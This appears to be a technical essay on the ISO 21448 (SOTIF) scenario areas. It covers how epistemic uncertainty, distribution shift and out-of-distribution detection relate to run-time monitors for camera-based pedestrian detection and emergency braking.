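# Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448, epistemic uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection

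## The four scenario areas of ISO 21448 and the case for run-time monitors

ISO 21448 is the international standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It covers driver-assistance and automated-driving functions that have no fault but can still endanger people because their sensors or algorithms can't handle some driving conditions. Part of the standard deals with scenarios that cause dangerous behaviour and that developers have not yet identified. Machine-learning researchers study a related problem, inputs that differ from a neural network's training data, using the terms epistemic uncertainty, distribution shift, out-of-distribution inputs and open-set recognition. Some engineers want to apply this research to SOTIF by running a monitor beside the network in the car to raise an alarm when the network meets something unfamiliar. Whether such alarms would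 catch the unidentified dangerous scenarios depends on how closely the machine-learning concepts match those in the standard, and on how well the monitors perform.

### What ISO 26262 leaves out

The older automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It addresses both random hardware failures and systematic faults, such as software bugs. It assumes that the intended function is itself safe, so that only a deviation from it can do harm. The introduction to ISO 21448 states this assumption explicitly (ISO, 2022).

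The assumption breaks down for functions that build a picture of their surroundings from cameras, radar or lidar. Such a function can run without a bug on sound hardware and still overlook a cyclist at dusk. Among the typical causes, ISO lists an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to varying sensor input, and adds that these matter in particular where a function uses machine learning. (A newer document, PAS 8800, complements ISO 21448 with a safety framework for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, as *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes.)

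SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as when developers never specified how the car should handle an uncommon road sign, or a performance limit, such as the short range of a sensor. ISO acknowledges that either could be called a systematic design fault, but addresses them in a separate standard because the remedies differ. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in town, but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

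### From triggering condition to hazardous behaviour

An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a specific condition of a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the perception algorithm's poor accuracy, and the hazardous behaviour is the braking. The triggering condition is whatever made the algorithm misread the sign, perhaps the angle or the light.

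For a system with several elements, ISO 21448 adds a step between the triggering condition and the hazardous behaviour. The triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element, such as the camera software, and that element produces a wrong output, called an output insufficiency. This may lead to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle by itself, or only in combination with wrong outputs from other elements, as when a radar that could have corrected the camera also fails. Hazardous behaviour causes harm only if someone is in a position to get hurt and nobody regains control in time, so a car that brakes for a road sign on an empty motorway behaves hazardously but harms no one.

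"Scenario" also has a technical meaning here. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather, the other road users and the vehicle itself. A scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. A camera network often works on a single image, which captures only part of one scene in a scenario.

### A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes

The example throughout is a camera-based pedestrian detector coupled to automatic emergency braking. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe an open system of this kind, SMIRK, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians in an industry-grade simulator, and they published its code with a complete safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. The safety case was large even though they deliberately kept the set of operating conditions minimal.

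Such a network learns from examples. Developers collect images and draw a rectangle, the bounding box, around every pedestrian. A training algorithm feeds the images to the network, compares the predicted boxes with the drawn ones, and adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times. The developers then test the finished network on images they kept out of training. The network's criteria for detecting a pedestrian therefore come from the collected images rather than from a written rule. Borg and colleagues used simulated images and found that these particularly limit the value of the negative examples, which teach the network what to ignore.

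SMIRK's detector belongs to the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"), which processes each image in a single pass. The network divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, predicts boxes that may contain an object, a confidence score for each box, and the object's class. Where several boxes cover the same object, the algorithm measures their overlap (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) and discards the duplicates. The output is a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. Other software then selects boxes, usually by a threshold on the score, and determines whether anyone is in the car's path.

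Two kinds of error are dangerous in this arrangement. The network may report a person where there is none, making the car brake sharply in front of the traffic behind it. Or it may miss a person who is there, in which case the output contains no box for that person and therefore no score for later software to check.

Production cars can fail to detect pedestrians, sometimes in conditions that few people would have predicted. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes tests of three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Researchers drove each car at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the track, and varied the dummy's clothes and the street lighting. When the dummy wore black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern similar to that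 on road workers' clothing, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at any lighting level. The Subaru stopped before reaching the dummy in every run of the study except one with the strips, in which it slowed by more than 80%. Brighter lighting did not reliably help. When the dummy wore white, the Honda slowed by an average of 95% at 10 lux but 62% at 20 lux.

IIHS says the cause remains unclear. The researchers tested whole vehicles, so the weakness may not lie in a perception network. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports equally uneven results from the American motoring organisation AAA, which tested four vehicles. At night, high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases and led to a complete loss of detection in others. Night-time avoidance in AAA's tests was improving quickly over this period, from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025.

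### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers have identified them and by whether they cause hazardous behaviour. That gives four areas.

| Area | Name since 2022 | Name in 2019 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | known, not hazardous | known safe | Keep it or enlarge it |
| 2 | known, hazardous | known unsafe | Evaluate the risk, and modify the function until hazardous behaviour is acceptably improbable |
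| 3 | unknown, hazardous | unknown unsafe | Make hazardous behaviour acceptably improbable through a suitable strategy of verification and validation |
| 4 | unknown, not hazardous | unknown safe | None |

The goals for areas 2 and 3 follow the 2022 edition, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises it. The goal for area 1 comes from the 2019 specification, published in Britain as BSI's *Road vehicles* (2019), which mentions area 4 only for completeness. The work described in the specification consists largely of moving scenarios between areas. Testers search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and each one they find moves from area 3 to area 2. Engineers then improve the function, or restrict its use, until the scenario belongs in area 1.

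The reflective strips show how this works, although IIHS does not use SOTIF terms. The strips, lit by the headlamps, are the triggering condition, some limit in the Honda and Mazda systems is the insufficiency, and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. Outsiders do not know whether the two makers' engineers had ever tried such clothing. If they had not, the scenario was in area 3 for those cars until the test with the dummy in strips, and it has been in area 2 since. For the Subaru, the same dummy on the same track was hazardous in one run at most. The area therefore depends on the vehicle and on what its developers know at the time, as well as on the scenario. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, likewise stress that the classification depends on how system and scenario interact.

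An unknown scenario can fall within the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions under which the developers specify that a driving function will work, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. A car that drives into snow when its ODD excludes snow has left the domain. But a pedestrian in reflective clothing on a city street at night is within the domain of any braking function meant for night-time use. Area 3 includes scenarios like the one with the pedestrian, which can't be detected by checking the weather or the map.

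People tend to draw the four areas as patches of a square, in which the size of a patch represents the number of scenarios, not their total risk. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and these vary enormously between scenarios. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a thousand unknown hazardous scenarios and a car meets each one once in a billion kilometres. Together they produce one hazardous encounter per million kilometres. A single scenario that a car meets once in ten thousand kilometres produces a hundred over the same distance. If the harm is equally severe, that scenario carries a hundred times the risk of the other thousand combined, although it takes up a thousandth of their area on the drawing.

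The standard's stated aim has moved in the same direction. In the 2019 text, developers were to argue that areas 2 and 3 are "sufficiently small" and that the remaining risk is therefore acceptable. In the 2022 text, as Reichenbächer and colleagues quote it, they argue directly that the residual risk from hazardous scenarios is "sufficiently low". Developers can evaluate that risk case by case only for known scenarios, so for unknown ones they have to rely on statistical testing. How to do this remains rather open. Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that the standard offers sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk but no metric for the size of the hazardous set. They also reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not yet meet the standard's requirements.

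### Changes of wording, and a second edition

The literature uses two sets of names for the same four areas. The 2019 specification has "safe" and "unsafe" scenarios. The draft that national bodies voted on in early 2021, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), has "known hazardous" and "unknown hazardous" scenarios in its clause titles, and the June 2022 edition kept "hazardous". Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, use the 2022 names, whereas *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, from October 2026, still uses "safe" and "unsafe". "Hazardous" is more exact because it refers to the vehicle's behaviour and leaves open whether anyone came to harm. Over the same years, "triggering event" became "triggering condition", which better fits causes such as low sun or worn lane markings.

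The 2022 edition also widened the scope from mainly driver assistance, in the 2019 text, to all levels of driving automation, and added a clause on the time after release. Work on a second edition began on 14 October 2025, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards body's entry for the project. ISO's *Road vehicles*, the entry for the new edition, lists it at the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The draft's scope statement is so far unchanged from 2022.

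### The argument for run-time monitors

Testing before release can shrink area 3 but cannot empty it. Learned perception adds a further difficulty. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) objects that both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 presuppose exhaustive, well-defined requirements, which nobody can write for what a pedestrian looks like. The objection is slightly overstated for ISO 21448, whose definition of an insufficiency expressly allows for an incomplete specification, but the difficulty is real. The paper proposes continued monitoring after release. One monitor in the vehicle checks the perception function with help from a second, independent perception path, and another looks for anomalies, to identify scenarios that no one foresaw.

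*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) explicitly links run-time monitoring to the four areas. Its detector learns from the objects in a training set, which represent areas 1 and 2, and then classifies each new object as either known or anomalous. Objects that deviate from the known data are anomalies and belong to areas 3 and 4.

To get from there to a safer car takes a chain of five premises. In terms of the pedestrian detector they run as follows.

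1. Unknown hazardous scenarios produce inputs unlike the training data. Developers gather images from situations that they have thought of or driven through. If nobody thought of reflective strips in the beam of the headlamps, the collection probably holds few such images or none.

2. Inputs unlike the training data raise the network's epistemic uncertainty, the part of its uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge and that more data or a better model could reduce. Alternatively they raise a novelty score, a number that expresses how far an input lies from the training data. The thought is that training fixes the network's answers only near the examples it had, and leaves them loose elsewhere.

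3. A monitor can measure that score while the car is driving. For each image *x* it computes a score *s*(*x*) and raises an alarm when *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *τ* that the developers chose beforehand. It has to do this on the car's own computer and keep pace with the camera.

4. High scores coincide with dangerous errors. Areas 3 and 4 are equally unknown, and a monitor that responds to unfamiliarity alone would raise an alarm in both. For the alarm to be about danger, the images with *s*(*x*) above *τ* must largely be those on which the detector misses a pedestrian or invents one. A dangerous error with a score below *τ* is a missed error, and an alarm on an image that the detector handled correctly is a false alarm.

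5. The vehicle can respond in time. Once the alarm sounds, the car must still be able to slow down, fall back on another sensor or hand over to the driver before harm occurs. At 25 mph it covers about 11 metres a second, so a pedestrian 25 metres ahead leaves a little over two seconds for everything.

These premises imply that a run-time monitor lowers the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios without anyone having to identify them in advance.

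## Aleatoric, epistemic and ontological uncertainty

The second premise of the argument for monitors is that inputs unlike the training data raise a network's epistemic uncertainty. This term has several definitions, and an input with high epistemic uncertainty under one may not have it under another.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, introduce the distinction by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. They could remove their uncertainty about the word by checking a dictionary, but no amount of study would remove their uncertainty about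 the next toss of a fair coin.

Engineers used this pair of terms in calculating the reliability of structures before it became popular in machine learning. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' usual spelling) if the modeller sees none. The two often occur together. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, so these estimates are also uncertain and improve with every year of data.

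In machine learning, the definitions refer to the trained model instead of the person who built it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, which remains however many observations one collects. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters, and enough data would remove it. For the pedestrian detector, a person 100 metres away who covers a handful of pixels is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because more pictures of distant people would add no pixels to this one. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht) mentions other sources of aleatoric uncertainty in traffic, such as people hidden behind parked cars and the unpredictable behaviour of those in full view. A person at close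 range in clothes that never occurred in training is a source of epistemic uncertainty, which training on pictures of such clothes would reduce.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty and model uncertainty. Training produces one of the networks that the chosen design allows, and with limited data it will probably not be the best of them. Approximation uncertainty is uncertainty about how far the trained network falls short of that best one, and it shrinks as the data grow. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about how far the best network the design allows may fall short of the best possible predictor. Hüllermeier and Waegeman regard model uncertainty as nearly absent in deep networks because they are so flexible, provided the data keep coming from the same source and the set of classes stays the same. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning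 Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) treats the risk of a wrong type of model as separate from aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Kendall and Gal tested whether estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty behave as the definitions require. They trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes from CamVid, a road dataset with 367 training images, using a quarter, a half and then all of the images. As the training set grew, the average epistemic score on the CamVid test images fell from 1.96 to 1.66 and then 1.36 (in thousandths), as it should. On photographs of indoor rooms, the network trained on all the images had an epistemic score of 11.8, almost nine times its score on streets. Training on more street scenes did not lower the score for rooms, which was 10.9 with a quarter of the images.

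This is direct evidence for the second premise, but for an easy case, because a living room differs from a street far more than a pedestrian in reflective strips differs from one in a coat. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty also more than doubled in the street-scene experiment, from 0.111 to 0.264, although Kendall and Gal conclude that it does not increase on unfamiliar data. It stayed about level in a second experiment, in which a network estimated depth from single images.

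### Splitting the entropy

A single probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about whose bias nothing is known. The probability of heads is one half for both. Telling the two cases apart requires the full range of models compatible with the data and each model's prediction. For neural networks, developers approximate this range with an ensemble, which is several networks trained separately for the same task, or with dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

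The most common way of turning such a set of predictions into numbers uses entropy. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It equals 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Write *y* for the answer, *x* for the image and *θ* for the parameters of a network, which vary from one member of the ensemble to the next. The decomposition is then

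*H*(*y* | *x*) = E_θ[*H*(*y* | *x*, *θ*)] + *I*(*y*; *θ* | *x*).

The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which is the mean of the entropies of the members' individual predictions. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which credits the approach to Depeweg and colleagues, explains why this term represents the aleatoric part. Fixing one network removes the uncertainty about which network is right, so any entropy left in its prediction must be aleatoric. Since nobody knows which network to fix, one averages over all of them. The remaining term is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which is how much one would learn about the answer, on average, by finding out which network is right. It is zero when all members give the same probability and grows as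 they diverge, so it is used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Two networks are enough to see how this works. Suppose each outputs a probability that the object ahead is a pedestrian.

| Network A | Network B | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy, "aleatoric" | Mutual information, "epistemic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
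| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When both networks output 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total is 1 bit. Each network's entropy is also 1 bit, so the whole total is aleatoric. A distant figure only a few pixels in size might produce this result. When one network outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average and total are the same as before. But *H*(0.99) and *H*(0.01) are both only about 0.08, which leaves 0.92 bits for the epistemic term. A monitor that used only the averaged probability could not distinguish these two situations. Milder disagreement produces little mutual information. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.6, the epistemic term is only 0.09 bits, even though the difference would matter a good deal to software that brakes above 0.8.

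In the last row, both networks output 0.99. Suppose the object is a shop-window dummy at the kerb, and neither network's training data included one. The total uncertainty is 0.08 bits and the epistemic term is zero, although nothing in the training data justifies either network's prediction. By symmetry, the values are the same if both networks output 0.01 for a real person wearing reflective strips. The epistemic term measures disagreement within the ensemble, so it reflects a lack of training data only if that lack makes the networks disagree.

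Ensemble members can agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a simple learner that separates two classes of points by drawing a rectangle around one of them. If the learner may use only upright rectangles, every rectangle that fits the training points gives the same answer for certain new points, so there is no uncertainty about them. If it may also use tilted rectangles, some that fit the data equally well give the opposite answer. The data and the new points are the same, so the earlier agreement came from the restriction to upright rectangles. Two networks with the same design and training images share many such restrictions, most of them undocumented.

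### Ontological uncertainty

Some safety engineers use a third term, ontological uncertainty, for gaps in the model itself. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020), written at the car-parts maker Bosch, distinguishes it from aleatory and epistemic uncertainty by how each arises in a model of a system. The paper's running example is a universe with two planets.

If the planets are perfect point masses, a model based on Newton's laws predicts their orbits with no uncertainty. The same planets can also be described by a statistical model, built from repeated observations of how often each one is in a given region of space. In that model, a planet's position at a given instant has aleatory uncertainty. The planets are the same in both cases, so this uncertainty comes from the choice of model.

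Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model is roughly right but imprecise. Real planets have uneven surfaces and unevenly distributed mass, so Newton's laws applied to point masses predict their motion only approximately. Integrating over the actual distribution of mass would be more accurate, but nobody has measured that distribution. In the statistical model, epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the observed and true frequencies, and it narrows with more observations. Gansch and Adee stress that in both cases the modellers know what they lack.

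Then the two planets begin to move in a way that neither model predicts, because of a third planet that nobody had seen. More observations of the two known planets would not have made either model right, since neither allowed for a third body. Gansch and Adee define ontological uncertainty as complete ignorance, in the model, of a relevant aspect of the system. They admit that its border with epistemic uncertainty is blurred, but suggest as a rule of thumb that epistemic uncertainty concerns whether a model is accurate, and ontological uncertainty whether it is correct. How surprised the observers are also helps to distinguish the two.

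A perception network's list of classes has the same limitation. If the list consists of "car" and "pedestrian", a typical classifier assigns the two classes probabilities that sum to 1, even when the object is a kangaroo. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same problem without using the word "ontological". They write that one can estimate a coin's bias from repeated tosses, but not if somebody may swap the coin between tosses or if a new rule adds the outcome "invalid". They consider it difficult, if not impossible, to assess uncertainty under such conditions.

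Gansch and Adee also show how developers can include the third kind in a safety analysis. They take a camera system that knows only cars and pedestrians, and draw up a small Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. In their illustration 60% of the objects on the road are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. The split between the three represents aleatory uncertainty, and the entry for "something else" represents ontological uncertainty. A table then lists what the camera system outputs for each. For a real pedestrian it outputs "pedestrian" with probability 0.9, "car" with 0.005 and "none" with 0.045. The remaining 0.05 goes to a state named "car/pedestrian", which the system never outputs. That state represents the developers' incomplete knowledge of how well the classifier performs. For unknown objects the table gives "none" a probability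 of 0.7, so on these figures the car would meet an unknown object and report nothing in 7% of encounters. (The printed row for unknown objects adds up to 0.9 instead of 1, so the example is best read as a demonstration of the method.)

The epistemic uncertainty in this table is the engineers' own, whereas the mutual information of an ensemble is a property of its networks, and the two can differ completely. Engineers may know from testing that their detector fails on people in wheelchairs, even though every network in the ensemble gives the same wrong answer. They may also not know why the networks disagree about an ordinary-looking pedestrian.

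The case for naming ontological uncertainty separately is practical, though the need is debatable because it resembles an extreme case of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's model uncertainty. More observation and refinement of the existing model reduce epistemic uncertainty, whereas an object missing from the model requires a new analysis of the domain and a larger model. For example, more pictures of cars and pedestrians would help the classifier tell them apart but would not enable it to name a kangaroo.

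### Objections to the dichotomy

Whether an uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what one is allowed to change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object, so some objects cannot be classified with certainty. A second measurement separates the classes. Similarly, a camera image taken at night may not distinguish a person from a post. If the camera is the only input, this uncertainty is aleatoric, but adding a thermal camera may remove much of it. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

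Time can also affect whether uncertainty is reducible. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) discusses a chatbot that is unsure of an answer but can ask the user another question. Its uncertainty is irreducible given only the conversation so far, but reducible if it can ask. Similarly, a braking system can reduce its uncertainty by waiting for more camera frames, if the car has time. The figure that covers a handful of pixels now will cover many more in a second or two.

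Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen anticipated this objection. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote them, the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", and an uncertainty that is aleatory in one model may be epistemic in another. On this view, modellers use the labels to show colleagues which uncertainties they intend to reduce. That answers the objection as long as everyone states the inputs, the type of model and the data they are holding fixed, which authors often don't do. Suppose the chosen type of model is too simple for the task. Some authors count the resulting error as aleatoric because more data will not reduce it, while others, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman, count it as epistemic because a better model would. The dispute continues, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the usual definition in its title.

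A more technical dispute concerns mutual information. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) questions whether expected entropy and mutual information are suitable measures, and whether the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total. The article on ICLR Blogposts explains the disagreement with an example. A learner has ruled out every model except two, one that answers "yes" with certainty and one that answers "no" with certainty. Mutual information is then at its maximum of 1 bit because the two models disagree completely. Under the axioms Wimmer and colleagues propose, however, epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the learner rules out models, so with two left it should be close to zero. It should be highest for a learner that has ruled out nothing and considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible.

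For the second learner, the average prediction is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The entropy *H*(*p*), averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 1, is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. A monitor with its threshold at 0.5 bits of mutual information would raise an alarm for the learner with two models left but not for the second learner, for which all values of *p* are still equally likely. A monitor of total entropy, which is 1 bit in both cases, would raise an alarm for both learners, but also for every familiar image that is merely blurred.

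Defenders of mutual information can reply that a decision depends on whether the remaining models lead to different actions, and two models that disagree completely do. That seems fair where the networks control a brake, but it does not make mutual information a measure of ignorance, which the second premise needs. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) addresses the criticism and proposes measuring uncertainty separately for each class. Other authors define epistemic uncertainty by how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of an input, a definition that does not use the ensemble's predictions.

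Even if one accepts the entropy decomposition in principle, its estimates may not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reimplemented nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty and compared eighteen of them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions, so the decomposition can be applied to them. For each of these, the paper ranked the test images by the aleatoric estimate and again by the epistemic estimate, then measured the rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. All twelve methods scored between 0.78 and 0.99, so images with a high value for one estimate tended to have a high value for the other.

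Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rare in ImageNet, so a network has both noisy and scarce data for them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of 0.45 at most. They also obtained a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing an ordinary network's own output with a score for how far an image lies from the training data. A much cleaner separation is therefore possible on this data than the decomposition achieves. In another test, they mixed normal photographs with artificially corrupted ones and used each method's uncertainty to pick out the corrupted ones. The measures of disagreement recommended in theory for this task often did not perform best.

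Part of the explanation is that a model trained on few images like the input also estimates the input's noise poorly. The "aleatoric" term is the expected entropy, averaged over the ensemble's own predictions, and it rises too because those predictions tend to be less decisive on unfamiliar images. The doubling of aleatoric entropy that Kendall and Gal measured on indoor rooms is consistent with this. The overlap is mainly a problem for developers, who want to know whether to collect more images or fit a better camera. It matters less for a monitor, since a car may have reason to be careful both when an object is unfamiliar and when it is too blurred to recognise. The benchmark also consists of photographs with one label each, so its results may not hold for a detector that has to find several people in a street scene.

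Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would abandon the dichotomy. They argue that researchers use the two words for at least four things: how uncertain a model's predictions are, how much of that uncertainty new data would remove, how accurate the model is, and how much the data vary. They start with a decision and a loss, which measures how bad each action is in each possible state of the world. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action under the model's own probabilities. Entropy and variance are special cases that follow from particular losses.

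The choice of loss function can change which of two inputs is judged more uncertain. Suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian has a loss of 100 and braking for nothing has a loss of 1. If the probability of a pedestrian is 0.5, the best action is to brake, with an expected loss of 0.5. If the probability is 0.01, braking is still the better action, with an expected loss of 0.99 against 1 for driving on. Entropy falls from 1 bit in the first case to 0.08 in the second, but uncertainty measured by the lowest expected loss almost doubles.

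The reducible part is then the amount by which new data would lower this expected loss on average. It depends on the loss, the learning method and the data the developers plan to collect. Images from motorway driving in summer, however many, will do little to reduce a detector's uncertainty about people on city streets at night. Mutual information becomes an estimate of the reduction that unlimited data would achieve, and the estimate is sometimes poor. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on models simple enough that they could calculate the true value. The estimate was far off with few data points and became accurate only as data accumulated. This is a problem for a monitor, which must recognise inputs for which there were few or no examples. Mutual information is still useful for choosing which images to label next. They found that it outperformed total entropy at this task, perhaps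 because the task depends only on how much the model would learn from the next few labels.

Their proposal removes much of the confusion over definitions, but it does not help with the two networks that both output 0.99 for a dummy at the kerb. The expected loss there is 0.01, which is misleadingly low, like the entropy, because both are calculated from the networks' own probabilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this limit and conclude that uncertainty alone does not reliably indicate whether to trust a model. Judging that also requires comparing the model's predictions with what was actually on the road.

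## Distribution shift, out-of-distribution inputs and open-set recognition

The case for monitors begins with the premise that unknown hazardous scenarios produce inputs unlike the training data. An input can differ from that data because conditions have changed, because the object belongs to a class absent from training, or because such inputs are rare. Machine-learning researchers have separate terms for these situations but do not all use them the same way.

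### Four kinds of distribution shift

Let *x* be the camera image of an object and *y* its class. This is a simplification, since a real detector outputs a list of boxes. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each combination of image and class. It equals *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the image multiplied by the probability of the class given that image, and it also equals *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*). In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. Later authors mostly call this "distribution shift". The kinds of shift differ in which of the factors above changes.

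| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Road example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | *p*(*x*) | *p*(*y*∣*x*) | Developers train on daytime images and the car drives at night |
| Label | *p*(*y*) | *p*(*x*∣*y*) | A city builds cycle lanes and the share of cyclists rises |
| Concept | *p*(*y*∣*x*) | *p*(*x*) | Riders of electric scooters, until now labelled "pedestrian", count as "cyclist" under a new rule |
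| Semantic | *p*(*y*) rises from zero for a class absent from training | Often *p*(*x*∣*y*) for the old classes | A kangaroo crosses in front of a car whose network knows only cars and pedestrians |

Covariate shift has many causes besides nightfall. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings, unexpectedly heavy fog, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain. Some gaps in the training data exist from the start because the missing images were too expensive or dangerous to collect.

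Label shift can make a network wrong without any image looking unfamiliar. Suppose cyclists are 10% of the people in the training images and pedestrians 90%, and a certain blurred shape is three times as likely to come from a cyclist as from a pedestrian. By Bayes' rule, the shape is a cyclist with probability 25%. If cyclists become 40% of the people on the road, that probability rises to 67%, and the best answer changes from pedestrian to cyclist. The shift in *p*(*y*) also changes *p*(*x*), as it generally does, but only by changing how often each kind of image appears, so a monitor that scores one image at a time cannot detect the shift. Such a monitor also misses sub-population shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes as a change in the weights of a mixture, such as when a fleet goes from 5% night driving to 50%.

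Papers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Hodge and colleagues give the arrival of a new class as an example of "label shift", and use "semantic shift" to cover both label shift and concept shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats "semantic" and "label" as synonyms, while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) separates them. Separating them seems better, because developers can correct for changed class proportions by reweighting, whereas a new class needs new images and a new label.

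Moreno-Torres and colleagues also restrict covariate shift to problems in which the input causes the class, as when a customer's behaviour determines whether a payment is fraudulent. In pedestrian detection, the pedestrian causes the pattern of pixels, so nightfall would not count as covariate shift under this definition. Computer-vision researchers ignore the restriction. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) instead separates the attributes that determine an object's category from those that can vary freely, such as lighting. Semantic and covariate shift can then vary independently, and a kangaroo at night is a large shift of both kinds.

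### The design domain, the training data and what the network learned

An unusual input may lie outside the operational design domain (ODD), outside the training distribution, or outside what the network has learned, and these cases are easy to confuse. Hodge and colleagues separate them with a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything that a system could encounter. W contains C, the ODD, which in turn contains M, the part of the ODD that the trained model covers. M has holes, labelled B.

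Their example is a traffic-sign detector for a car developed for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign may lie inside C but outside M because it appears in only a few training images. The holes contain signs that the data covered but the network failed to learn. This can happen when developers choose the training settings that give the best overall score, because missing one sign barely lowers that score.

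Each question needs different evidence. The ODD is a written specification, the training distribution depends on what data the developers collected, and only tests of the finished network can show what it learned. Hodge and colleagues call the holes out-of-distribution "with respect to" the model, which is a loose use of the term. If the training set contained two thousand pictures of a sign that the network never learned, a new picture of that sign would still come from the training distribution in the ordinary sense. A monitor that measures distance from the training images would place the new picture close to them and raise no alarm.

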